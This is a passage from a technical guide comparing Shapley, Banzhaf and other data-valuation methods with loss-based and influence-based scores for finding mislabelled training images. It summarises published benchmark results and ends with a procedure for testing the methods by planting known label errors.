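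Let C(n − 2, k) be the number of ways to choose k of the other n − 2 images. The published margins are:

Leave-one-out: τ

Shapley: τ · (n − 1) / √[sum of 1/C(n − 2, k) for k from 0 to n − 2]

Banzhaf: τ · 2^(n/2 − 1)

| Training images | Leave-one-out | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | τ | 5.8τ | 16τ |
| 100 | τ | 70τ | about 6 × 10¹⁴ τ |
| 2,000 | τ | 1,413τ | about 5 × 10³⁰⁰ τ |

A change in subset scores disturbs the ranking most when it falls on the subsets with the largest weights. Leave-one-out puts all its weight on the subsets that lack a single image, so a small change in their scores is enough to alter the ranking. The Shapley value gives the empty subset as much weight as all the subsets of any one middle size combined. The Banzhaf value weights all subsets equally, and Wang and Jia prove that no semivalue has a larger margin against such changes.

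A direct calculation gives margins smaller by a factor of √2 in all three cases, so the comparison between the methods stays the same. With two images, for example, lowering one utility by τ/2 and raising the other by τ/2 produces a tie, and the size of that change is τ/√2.

The Banzhaf margins are enormous, but the total noise also grows with the number of subsets. If the utilities are typically off by r, the total noise is r · 2^(n/2), so the corrected Banzhaf margin covers noise up to r = 0.35τ, however many images there are. In a subset of 1,000 images, swapping one clean image for a mislabelled one probably changes accuracy by a few hundredths of a percentage point at most. Seed noise is probably around one percentage point, which is far outside the guarantee, but the Banzhaf rankings still agreed well.

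They could do so because the guarantee is for the worst case, in which every error pushes the same pair of images towards a reversal. Errors from random seeds are closer to independent, so they largely cancel when averaged over many subsets. This would help exact Shapley values too. With 2,000 images and independent noise of one point per subset, each value would be off by only about 2/n = 0.001 points, a fifteenth of the average value in the earlier example. The Shapley rankings therefore agree poorly mainly because the values were estimated from 25 random orders, and the theorem covers only exact values. Wang and Jia acknowledge that their experiments also depend on the estimators. They list their worst-case noise model as a limitation and leave modelling the actual pattern of training randomness to future work.

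A stable ranking can also be useless for finding wrong labels. Sorting the images by file name gives the same order every time.

### Detection scores with neural networks

Wang and Jia tested detection with 10% of the labels wrong and flagged the lowest-valued 10%. The models were not the same as in the test with five seeds. For CIFAR-10 they used only dogs and cats, represented by embeddings of 512 numbers from a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, and trained a network with one hidden layer. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST they trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on raw pixels. These are the F1 scores for 2,000 images, with standard errors in parentheses:

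| Data | Banzhaf | Shapley | Leave-one-out | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, dogs and cats | 0.220 (0.003) | 0.152 (0.023) | 0.086 (0.020) | 0.10 |
| MNIST | 0.193 (0.017) | 0.135 (0.025) | 0.165 (0.009) | 0.10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.156 (0.018) | 0.135 (0.016) | 0.164 (0.014) | 0.10 |

With 200 wrong labels and 200 flagged images, an F1 of 0.22 means finding 44 errors. Shapley values find about 30, leave-one-out 17 and guessing 20. Banzhaf values clearly do best on the CIFAR-10 embeddings. On MNIST their lead over leave-one-out is small compared with the standard errors, and on Fashion-MNIST leave-one-out is slightly ahead. None of these methods would save a reviewer much work, since at least three quarters of the flagged images have correct labels.

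The same experiment included nine tabular datasets of 200 examples each. The average F1 was 0.44 for the Shapley value, 0.39 for Banzhaf and 0.11 for leave-one-out. Shapley beat Banzhaf on four datasets, lost on four and tied on one. Every dataset had a budget of 100,000 samples, which gives 500 random orders of 200 examples but only 50 orders of 2,000. So Banzhaf had its advantage where the Shapley estimates were poor, as the calculation for the seeds would predict.

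### Why OpenDataVal found Banzhaf near chance

The OpenDataVal benchmark (2023) put Data Banzhaf in its weakest group, with F1 scores close to those from guessing. Two other studies that tested Banzhaf can help explain why. The Threshold KNN-Shapley paper (2023) included it as a comparison. *[Re] Classwise-Shapley values for data valuation* (Semmler and de Benito Delgado, 2024) added it when repeating the experiments of the CS-Shapley paper, which proposed a class-by-class variant of the Shapley value.

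| Study | Model | Training examples | Trainings for Banzhaf | Validation examples | Result for Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Jia, image embeddings | small neural network | 2,000 | 100,000 | not stated | F1 0.22, chance 0.10 |
| Jiang and colleagues (OpenDataVal) | logistic regression | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | F1 near chance |
| Threshold KNN-Shapley, tabular data | logistic regression | 2,000 | 10,000 | 200 | AUROC 0.53, chance 0.50 |
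| Semmler and de Benito Delgado | four classifiers | mostly 500 | 5,000 | mostly 500 | CS-Shapley better at finding wrong labels |

The cut-off can't be the main reason, because several other methods in the benchmark did much better than random values under the same rule.

Using logistic regression may explain why Banzhaf didn't perform best. Logistic regression's results hardly vary between runs, so Banzhaf's greater stability under random seeds helps little. But that should leave Banzhaf level with the other methods, so it doesn't explain why Banzhaf performed close to random guessing.

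The subset size is also unlikely to be the cause. Banzhaf subsets contain about half the training data, and in subsets that large the correct labels may already outweigh a wrong one. But OpenDataVal's subsets held about 500 examples, and Wang and Jia got better results with subsets of about 1,000.

The most likely cause is the number of models trained. Suppose that models trained on random halves of OpenDataVal's 1,000 examples vary in accuracy with a standard deviation of two percentage points, and that the 50 wrong labels in such a half lower accuracy by two points in total, or 0.04 points each. With 1,000 models, each Banzhaf value compares two groups of about 500 and has a standard error of 2 · √(2/500) = 0.13 points, about three times the effect of a wrong label. With 100,000 models, the error is 0.013 points. If the examples differed in no other way, the AUROC would be about 0.59 with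 1,000 models and 0.99 with 100,000. Real data are harder than this, as Wang and Jia's F1 of 0.22 shows.

The small validation set probably made this worse, because with only 100 examples, a wrong training label often affects none of the predictions used to measure accuracy.

None of the four studies changed one of these factors while keeping the others fixed, so the explanation remains untested. Semmler and de Benito Delgado came closest to a test in their 2024 study. They flagged as many examples as there were wrong labels and used far more validation data than OpenDataVal, and Banzhaf still wasn't the best detector. But they used only 5,000 model trainings for Banzhaf and on the order of 125,000 for the Shapley methods.

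They also estimated Banzhaf values from random orders, which took much more computation and gave comparable or worse results. This is weaker evidence against the budget explanation than it seems, because with 500 examples, about 95% of the Banzhaf weight falls on subsets of 228 to 271 examples, so only about 9% of the steps in a random order provide much information. Rerunning OpenDataVal with sample reuse and 100,000 models would be a better test, and is feasible with logistic regression.

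### CS-Shapley: a different utility, tested on several classifiers

Accuracy on the whole validation set can hide what an image does to its own class. *CS-Shapley*, published in 2022, replaces accuracy with a utility that depends on the image's given label:

v = a_in · e^(a_out)

Here a_in is the number of correct predictions on validation images with that label, divided by the size of the whole validation set. The score a_out is defined the same way for validation images with any other label, so a_in + a_out is the ordinary accuracy.

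Suppose both scores are 0.40 before an image joins a subset, so that v = 0.597:

| | a_in | a_out | Accuracy | v | Change in v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image that helps its own class | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.620 | +0.024 |
| Image that harms its own class | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.81 | 0.594 | −0.003 |

Ordinary accuracy rises by 0.01 in both cases. Under the new utility, only the image that helps its own class gets credit, because an image that makes its own class harder to recognise may well have a wrong label. But a dog labelled "cat" can still raise a_in by making a model more likely to predict "cat".

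To compute the values, the method draws a random set of images from the other classes, adds the images with the given label in a random order, and credits each one with the resulting change in v. It does this for 500 such sets and averages the results.

The detection test used nine datasets, with the labels of a random 20% of the training examples shuffled. Its score was the area under the curve of precision against recall, which for a random ranking is about the share of wrong labels and so at most 0.20. Besides logistic regression, it used a support vector machine (SVM) with a radial kernel, a classifier that can draw curved boundaries between classes. These are the results for the image datasets:

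| Data | Logistic regression: CS-Shapley | Data Shapley | Leave-one-out | SVM: CS-Shapley | Data Shapley | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two classes | 0.450 | 0.429 | 0.275 | 0.387 | 0.317 | 0.272 |
| Fashion-MNIST, two classes | 0.570 | 0.554 | 0.340 | 0.512 | 0.382 | 0.239 |
| MNIST, two classes | 0.831 | 0.815 | 0.280 | 0.837 | 0.663 | 0.300 |
| MNIST, ten classes | 0.877 | 0.933 | 0.371 | 0.674 | 0.747 | 0.254 |

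Replacing logistic regression with the SVM lowered Data Shapley's score by 0.11 to 0.19 on every dataset. With logistic regression, Data Shapley and CS-Shapley differ by about 0.02 on the two-class datasets, so the choice of classifier mattered far more than the choice of method. With the SVM, CS-Shapley has a clear lead on two-class data. On ten classes, Data Shapley is better with both classifiers. The paper suggests that CS-Shapley may do worse there because of the simple way it draws out-of-class images, and that raising the minimum number of them may help when there are many classes.

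Semmler and de Benito Delgado confirmed in 2024 that CS-Shapley helps in the settings of the original paper, especially for finding wrong labels. Banzhaf was better at finding the examples whose removal lowers accuracy most, except on very unbalanced data with many classes. They also drew new training, validation and test examples for every run, and found that CS-Shapley's results in the removal experiments varied more than those of most other methods. A reviewer usually has only one training set and one validation set, so they can't average out this variation.

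The two papers reach different conclusions about whether values computed with one classifier are useful for another. The 2022 paper computed values with a fast classifier, removed the highest-valued examples and retrained a different classifier on the rest. Accuracy fell in much the same pattern, even when the values came from logistic regression and the retrained model was a neural network. Reusing values this way would save a lot of computation, since valuing one of the tabular datasets with that network directly would have taken nearly four months.

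In the 2024 repetition, the effect was small and often hard to detect, and with a second target classifier the transfer failed almost completely. The failures didn't follow class imbalance or any other obvious property of the data, so they don't help in choosing a low-compute model. Both papers measured transfer by removing examples and retraining, not by finding wrong labels.

### How much rankings move when the model or the score changes

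Tamine and colleagues (2025) compared the effects of changing the model and changing the score. They used small tabular datasets with 100 training and 50 test examples. Each comparison starts from values computed with logistic regression and accuracy. They then replaced either logistic regression with a small neural network, or accuracy with F1 or with log loss, which is the cross-entropy loss on the test examples. For the change of score, they reused the same random orders and kept the model fixed, so nothing else could affect the ranking. The table gives the rank correlation with the original ranking:

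| Data | Shapley: neural network | Shapley: F1 | Shapley: log loss | Banzhaf: neural network | Banzhaf: F1 | Banzhaf: log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 0.62 | 0.99 | −0.76 | 0.67 | 0.98 | 0.22 |
| Titanic | 0.71 | −0.20 | −0.71 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| Heart | 0.65 | 0.71 | −0.04 | 0.93 | 0.96 | −0.10 |
| Wind | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.34 |

Tamine and colleagues conclude that changing the model shifts the ranking less than changing the score does. In these four datasets, this mostly holds for log loss but not for F1. Switching to the neural network changed the Banzhaf ranking more than switching to F1 did on all four, and the Shapley ranking on three, although the standard errors for the neural network reach 0.22. Log loss nearly reversed the Shapley ranking on two of the datasets, but its sensitivity to changes too small to alter any prediction makes it appealing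 when the validation set is small.

One measure of robustness starts from two scores that together determine most two-class metrics, at least approximately. The first is the share of test examples that the model correctly labels positive, and the second is the share that it labels positive, whether correctly or not. Each training example has a value under both scores, so it can be plotted as a point in a plane. Semivalues are linear, so an example's value under a weighted mix of the two scores is the same mix of its two values. Each choice of metric therefore corresponds to a direction in the plane, and the ranking is the order of the points along that direction.

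The measure, R_p, is the average angle the direction must turn before p pairs of examples swap places, divided by its maximum of 45 degrees. On a credit dataset with 100 examples, a tenth of all pairs had swapped after about 4 degrees for Shapley and about 37 degrees for Banzhaf. Banzhaf points lie almost on a straight line through the origin, so most directions give nearly the same order. On the Titanic data, the two scores change most similarly when an example is added to a middle-sized subset, where nearly all the Banzhaf weight falls.

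This advantage probably matters little for images in equally sized classes. On a small set of handwritten digits, with a neural network and a choice between accuracy and average F1 over the ten classes, R_p was 0.78 for Shapley and 0.82 for Banzhaf. The difference was no larger than the standard errors.

Changes at the bottom of the ranking matter most to a reviewer. In Diehl and Wilson's 2025 experiments, 2% to 5% of examples moved into or out of the lowest-valued 10%. That would be 20 to 50 images in a set of 1,000, so at least 50 to 80 of the 100 suspects would appear on every version of the list. Diehl and Wilson changed only one design choice at a time and used logistic regression and ridge regression. Neural networks would add variation from random seeds.

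Replacing the utility V with an increasing function of V, such as its square root, doesn't change the leave-one-out ranking, because every image's value compares the same full-data utility with the utility after removing that image. The replacement can change Shapley and Banzhaf rankings, because these values average differences over many subsets, and a nonlinear change to V gives some of those differences more weight than others.

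Changing the score requires no retraining if the developer has saved each model's predictions on the validation images. A reviewer can then compute the values under several reasonable scores and check first the images at the bottom of every ranking.

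## Shapley and Banzhaf values compared with loss-based cleaning

Few experiments have tested data values and loss-based scores on the same corrupted labels, because papers that propose a data value mostly compare it with other data values. Wang and Jia compared Banzhaf values with the Shapley value, leave-one-out and four versions of Beta Shapley, and Wang and colleagues compared Threshold KNN-Shapley only with other data values. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* covers only scores that come from ordinary training or cross-validation, so it excludes every data value that needs retraining on subsets.

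That leaves one direct test from 2021, the benchmarks that include Data-OOB, and several recent studies of influence scores.

### Beta Shapley against confident learning

The direct test is in *Beta Shapley*, where Kwon and Zou ran confident learning on the same fifteen datasets as their own values. With 10% of the labels flipped, these were the average F1 scores:

| Method | Average F1 |
|---|---|
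| Beta(16, 1) | 0.458 |
| Beta(4, 1) | 0.451 |
| Confident learning | 0.42 |
| Data Shapley | 0.411 |
| KNN-Shapley | 0.409 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.178 |

Confident learning performed slightly worse than the two values that favour small subsets and about as well as Data Shapley and KNN-Shapley. Several conditions in the comparison helped the data values.

Each dataset had only 200 training examples, and confident learning trained each model on fewer because it uses cross-validation. The data values were computed with another 200 validation examples (10% of them mislabelled), which confident learning doesn't use, so they were based on twice as much labelled data. Kwon and Zou kept sampling until a convergence statistic fell below 1.0005 (1.1 is a common limit), so the values were close to exact. That much sampling is feasible with 200 examples and logistic regression, but not with 50,000 images.

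The labels had only two classes, which makes errors harder to spot from predictions. At 10% noise with two classes, an ideal model gives the true class 9 times the probability of the wrong one. With ten classes, it gives the true class 81 times the probability of any particular wrong class. For the image datasets, the classifier received ResNet-18 embeddings reduced to 32 dimensions. Confident learning normally chooses its own cut-off, while k-means set the cut-off for the data values, so part of the 0.04 gap may come from the cut-offs rather than the rankings.

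Kwon and Zou repeated the comparison on real errors in the CIFAR-100 test set. On the three pairs of tree classes with the most errors, Beta(16, 1) scored 0.307 and confident learning 0.273. Beta Shapley scored higher even though confident learning had an advantage, because Northcutt and colleagues had used it to find those errors. But three pairs is a small sample, and over the ten most confused pairs Beta(16, 1) scored only 0.225.

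In the OpenDataVal benchmark, by contrast, the best detector was Data-OOB, which uses held-out predictions and beat the Shapley methods on most datasets. The two results are compatible because confident learning uses a single held-out prediction, which is noisy when the model has seen fewer than 200 examples, while Data-OOB averages hundreds of them.

### Self-influence

An influence score estimates, without retraining, how much a training image changes the model's loss on another image. Self-influence estimates how much training on an image lowers the loss on that same image. A correctly labelled photograph of a dog has low self-influence, because the model can learn its label from the other dogs. A dog labelled "cat" has high self-influence, because nothing else in the data supports that label and the model fits it only by training on that image.

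Let g be the gradient of the image's loss with respect to the model's weights. There are two common versions:

Influence function: g · H⁻¹ · g

TracIn: sum of r(t) · ‖g(t)‖² over the saved checkpoints t

H is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, which describes how sharply the loss on the other images rises when the weights change. The learning rate at checkpoint t is r(t). Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, write the first version with a minus sign but still rank by size.

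Both versions essentially measure the size of the image's own gradient, as *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) points out, and that makes self-influence a close relative of the loss. The link is easiest to see for the last layer of a network, which receives a vector a and produces the logits. If p_y is the probability of the given label, then

‖g‖² = ‖a‖² · [(1 − p_y)² + sum of p_j² over all other classes j]

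With ten classes, 20% random label noise and a network that has learned only the label frequencies within each true class, the bracketed term is 0.044 for a correctly labelled dog and 1.6 for a dog labelled "cat", or 36 times as much. Once the network has memorised the wrong label and gives it a probability of 0.99, the term is at most 0.0002. So self-influence, like the loss, shrinks as the network memorises wrong labels, unless it includes checkpoints from early in training.

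*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020) introduced TracIn. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-56 network, TracIn found more than 80% of the mislabelled images in the first 20% of its ranking, while influence functions and a third method found fewer than half. Later results depend on the data and the checkpoints. *Data Valuation Without Training of a Model* (2023) compared TracIn at 20% label noise with a score that requires no training. TracIn was better on CIFAR-100 and worse on Fashion-MNIST. The comparison used checkpoints from the 20th epoch onwards, by which time the network had probably memorised some of the wrong labels in Fashion-MNIST, the easier dataset.

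Small training sets are hard for self-influence too. *Integrated Influence* (Yang, Gu and Sun, 2025) compares its method with three older ones on 1,000 images with 10% of the labels flipped. The AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.89 on MNIST. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-9, it ranged from 0.68 for TracIn to 0.74 for the new method, and the influence function ran out of memory.

### Self-influence against influence on validation images

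Influence scores allow a fairly clean comparison between data values and loss-based cleaning, because one estimator can produce both kinds of score. The sum of a training image's influence on all the validation images approximates its leave-one-out value, with loss as the utility. The image's influence on itself is a loss-based score.

Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, made this comparison with TracIn on a tenth of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. They fine-tuned pretrained networks on data with 10% random label noise, and flagged as many images as there were errors. Self-influence detected the wrong labels best. Three signals that used clean validation images did worse:

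- The plain sum over validation images did worst, because positive and negative influences cancel out. A dog labelled "cat" raises the loss on validation dogs and lowers it on some validation cats.
- The average of the absolute influences avoids the cancellation but ignores classes.
- The third signal compares images within the same class, and still did not beat self-influence.

Self-influence performed worse at lower noise rates, within a range of 1% to 30%, and when all the errors were in one class. Part of the drop at low noise comes from how F1 is calculated. The validation signals approximate leave-one-out, the weakest of the common data values, so the experiment provides little evidence about Shapley or Banzhaf values.

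### The case for data values: harm to a task, and labels you trust

A loss-based score does not show which wrong labels affect the model's predictions. Suppose two dogs are both labelled "cat" and both have a loss of 3.8. One looks like a thousand other dogs in the training set, whose labels outweigh its own. The other belongs to a breed with three photographs, so its label determines how the model classifies that breed. A data value can distinguish the two if the validation set contains that breed. The hard-label Banzhaf values in *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification* were therefore poor at finding random errors, but correcting the labels they selected raised accuracy most.

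Trusted validation labels are also independent evidence. A loss-based score assumes that the right label is the most common one among similar images, and *CAVA* (2026) shows what happens when it isn't. The experiment used complementary labels, each of which names a class that the image does *not* show. A label is wrong if the image does show that class. With M classes and a share η of wrong labels, the correct labels are spread over M − 1 classes, so the wrong label becomes the most common one as soon as

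η > (1 − η) / (M − 1), which simplifies to η > 1/M

The threshold is 10% for CIFAR-10 and 5% for a 20-class version of CIFAR-100. Above it, the small-loss rule and Data-OOB both reversed their rankings, rating the mislabelled images as the best data, and Data-OOB's AUROC fell to almost zero. With ten classes, ordinary random noise would need a rate above 90% to cause this reversal, but it can happen within a group of similar images. If annotators label most photographs of one wolf-like dog breed "wolf", a loss-based score will flag the few correctly labelled "dog".

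Clean validation images don't always prevent such failures. In the same experiment, TW-LAVA, a variant of the LAVA data value, used 2,000 validation images and still reversed its ranking on CIFAR-10 at 5% noise. At that noise level, which is below the threshold, Data-OOB and the small-loss rule rank images in the right direction.

The best evidence for trusted labels comes from Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima*. They used CIFAR-10 images with human annotation errors, not random noise, and scored each training image by its influence on a clean validation set. These are the AUROCs for the noisiest version, in which about 40% of the labels are wrong:

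| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| DataInf, end of training | 0.55 |
| TracIn | 0.66 |
| LiSSA, end of training | 0.66 |
| LiSSA, best checkpoint | 0.79 |
| DataInf, best checkpoint | 0.81 |
| New score, after tuning the model on the validation set | 0.96 |

LiSSA and DataInf both approximate the influence function. Choosing the best checkpoint requires knowing which labels are wrong, so a user could not reproduce those two rows.

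The new score first tunes the noisy model on the clean validation images. It then computes g · H⁻¹ · g for each training image, which is the self-influence formula except that H comes from the validation images. The standard influence formula had an AUROC of 0.42 on the same tuned model, which is worse than guessing. Tuning on the clean labels helped because the model no longer fitted the noisy ones, and the score then measured how badly each training image fitted that model. KAIROS scores labels in much the same way. So a clean validation set can be useful in a loss-based score, without Shapley weights or marginal contributions.

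### The case for loss-based scores: one training run on everything

A loss-based score needs little beyond the training run that a developer was going to do anyway. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* identifies one version as the most reliable choice when nothing is known about the noise. No method came first everywhere, but this one was consistently near the top across image and tabular data. It averages the probabilities over all epochs and then takes a margin:

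score = ln(largest average probability of any other class) − ln(average probability of the given label)

Suppose an image of a bird is labelled "dog". Over four epochs the network gives "dog" probabilities of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.9, and "bird" 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.05. The averages are 0.34 for "dog" and 0.56 for "bird", so the score is 0.51. A positive score means that another class had a higher average probability than the label. The last epoch alone would have made the label look correct. Unlike AUM, which averages margins of logits, this score averages probabilities, so a few epochs with extreme logits cannot dominate it.

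In the benchmark, cross-validation also did not consistently improve detection. Most scores other than confident learning did better with a single run on the whole dataset, which also takes less compute.

The main weakness of loss-based cleaning is that it can confuse hard images with mislabelled ones. Zhu and Cangelosi ranked the original MNIST training digits by self-influence, inspected the top 20 by hand and judged 16 to be "wrongly labeled or ambiguous". An ambiguous digit, such as a 3 that looks like an 8, may have the right label, and deleting it would remove a useful example. Some methods for choosing training data instead keep images with high losses, because the model still has something to learn from them. Kessler, Le and Nguyen (2024), in *SAVA*, warn that such methods tend to favour images with wrong labels.

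Data values don't fully solve this problem, because a correctly labelled photograph of an unusual breed gets credit only if the validation set contains similar images. If the breed makes up one in a thousand images, a validation set of 1,000 has about a 37% chance of containing none. KNN-Shapley will then compare the photograph with nearby validation images of other classes, and its value may well be negative.

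Checking 1,000 validation labels also takes time that a reviewer could spend checking 1,000 suspect training images. KNN-Shapley can work without this check if validation errors are random and rare, but not if annotators made the same mistakes in the training and validation sets.

### What each method needs

The last column gives the largest dataset on which the studies covered so far ran each method, whether for detection or only for timing.

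| Method | Trainings for 50,000 images | Validation labels | Pretrained embeddings | Largest dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of average probabilities | 1 | no | no | CIFAR-sized |
| AUM | 2 half-length runs | no | no | Tiny ImageNet, 100,000 images |
| Self-influence (TracIn) | 1, with saved checkpoints | no | no | CIFAR-10, 50,000 images |
| Confident learning | 4 or 5 | no | no | ImageNet, 1.3 million images |
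| Data-OOB | about 1,000 simple models | no | yes, for images | 1 million examples (timing only) |
| KNN-Shapley | 0, but one sort per validation image | yes | yes | 10 million images (timing only) |
| Banzhaf with sample reuse | 1,000 or many more | yes | in practice | 2,000 images |
| Data Shapley | up to 50,000 per random order | yes | in practice | about 3,000 examples |

Retraining methods are still limited to small datasets. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and allowed Data Shapley 1,000 training runs. Without truncation, that is enough for one random ordering of the images, which gives one marginal contribution per image.

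To compare training times, suppose that a deep network takes 30 minutes to train on 50,000 images, that logistic regression on stored embeddings takes 10 seconds, and that both times are proportional to the number of images. Confident learning with five parts trains each network on 40,000 images. Each Banzhaf subset has about 25,000 images, and the trainings in a Shapley order use 25,000 images on average.

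| Method | Trainings | Deep network | Logistic regression on embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of average probabilities | 1 | 30 minutes | 10 seconds |
| Confident learning, five parts | 5 | 2 hours | 40 seconds |
| Banzhaf with sample reuse | 1,000 | 10 days | 1.4 hours |
| Data-OOB | 1,000 | 21 days | 2.8 hours |
| Data Shapley, one full random order | 50,000 | 17 months | 3 days |

KNN-Shapley with 5,000 validation images takes 5,000 sorts, which a graphics card finishes in under a minute once the embeddings exist.

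Banzhaf and Data-OOB look similar in this table, but 1,000 trainings give much more precise values with Data-OOB. For each image, about 370 models that were not trained on it predict its label, which is enough to tell a common label from a rare one. A Banzhaf value is instead the difference in validation accuracy between two groups of about 500 models. Suppose 40% noise lowers accuracy by 24 percentage points, as it did for the eight-layer network of Lemire Paquin and colleagues. A random half of the data has 10,000 wrong labels, so each one lowers accuracy by about 0.0024 points. If accuracy varies between models with a standard deviation of 0.3 points, the standard error of a Banzhaf value is 0.3 · √(2/500), or 0.019 points, which is eight times the effect of a wrong label. If the images differed in no other way, the AUROC would be about 0.54. Reducing the standard error to the size of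 the effect would take more than 60,000 trainings.

For a collection of this size, the realistic choice is between a loss-based score and KNN-Shapley. Someone who has embeddings but no validation labels can also compare each image's label with those of its nearest training images. *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images* lists SimiFeat (2022) as a detector of this kind. For very large collections with clean validation data, another option is LAVA, which compares whole datasets at once, but it needs at least 74 GB of memory for a table of 100,000 by 100,000 distances, or 7,450 GB for a million by a million. SAVA, from Kessler and colleagues, compares them in batches and scales to millions of images.

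### Testing both on your own images

Published scores can't settle which method will work better on a particular collection, since the classes, the embedding and the noise rate all differ. On CIFAR-10, for example, KNN-Shapley and confident learning have each reached an AUROC above 0.99, but in different studies with different networks. Adding known errors to your own data gives a direct comparison:

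1. Check a few hundred random labels by hand to estimate the share that are already wrong. Set aside a validation set of at least 1,000 images, and check its labels too if you suspect that annotators make systematic mistakes.
2. Pick a share of the training images at random, for example 5%, and replace each label with a different class. Keep a list of these images and their original labels. Stay near the estimated real noise rate, because precision rises with the number of errors.
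3. Train one network on the altered labels, save its probabilities for every image at every epoch, and compute the margin of the average probabilities.
4. Compute KNN-Shapley values for the same altered labels, with embeddings from a network that never trained on them.
5. Decide how many images you can afford to review, and count the planted errors among that many top suspects from each method. Also count the planted errors that only one of the methods found. If there are many, it may be better to split the review between both lists.
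6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 about five times, with new random images and new starting weights each time.
7. Restore the original labels, run the better method again, and review its list.

Counting only planted errors understates precision, because some of the other suspects really are mislabelled. If 2% of 50,000 labels were wrong to begin with and you plant 2,500 more errors, about 950 of the original errors remain among the untouched images. If the top 500 suspects include 300 planted errors, and the original errors are equally easy to find, the list should also contain about 114 original errors. Precision is then about 83% instead of 60%. It will be lower after step 7, because only the original 1,000 errors are left to find.

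The comparison should be repeated because a single run can favour either method by chance. With 300 hits in 500, the standard error of the precision is about two percentage points, even before counting variation in training. Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, trained a small network on MNIST twice, swapping only the order of two images, and the influence score of one of them changed greatly. Both methods should therefore score the same altered labels in each round, and the comparison should use the difference in their precision. If KNN-Shapley leads by 3, 1, −2, 4 and 2 points in five rounds, its average lead is 1.6 points with a standard error of about 1. That lead is too small to justify choosing it over a method that needs no validation labels.

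Replacing labels at random tests only random errors. A second run of the same procedure can test how the methods handle human mistakes by giving each picked image the label of the class people most often confuse it with, such as "truck" for a car. These errors are harder for AUM to find, and also for KNN-Shapley if the validation labels share them.
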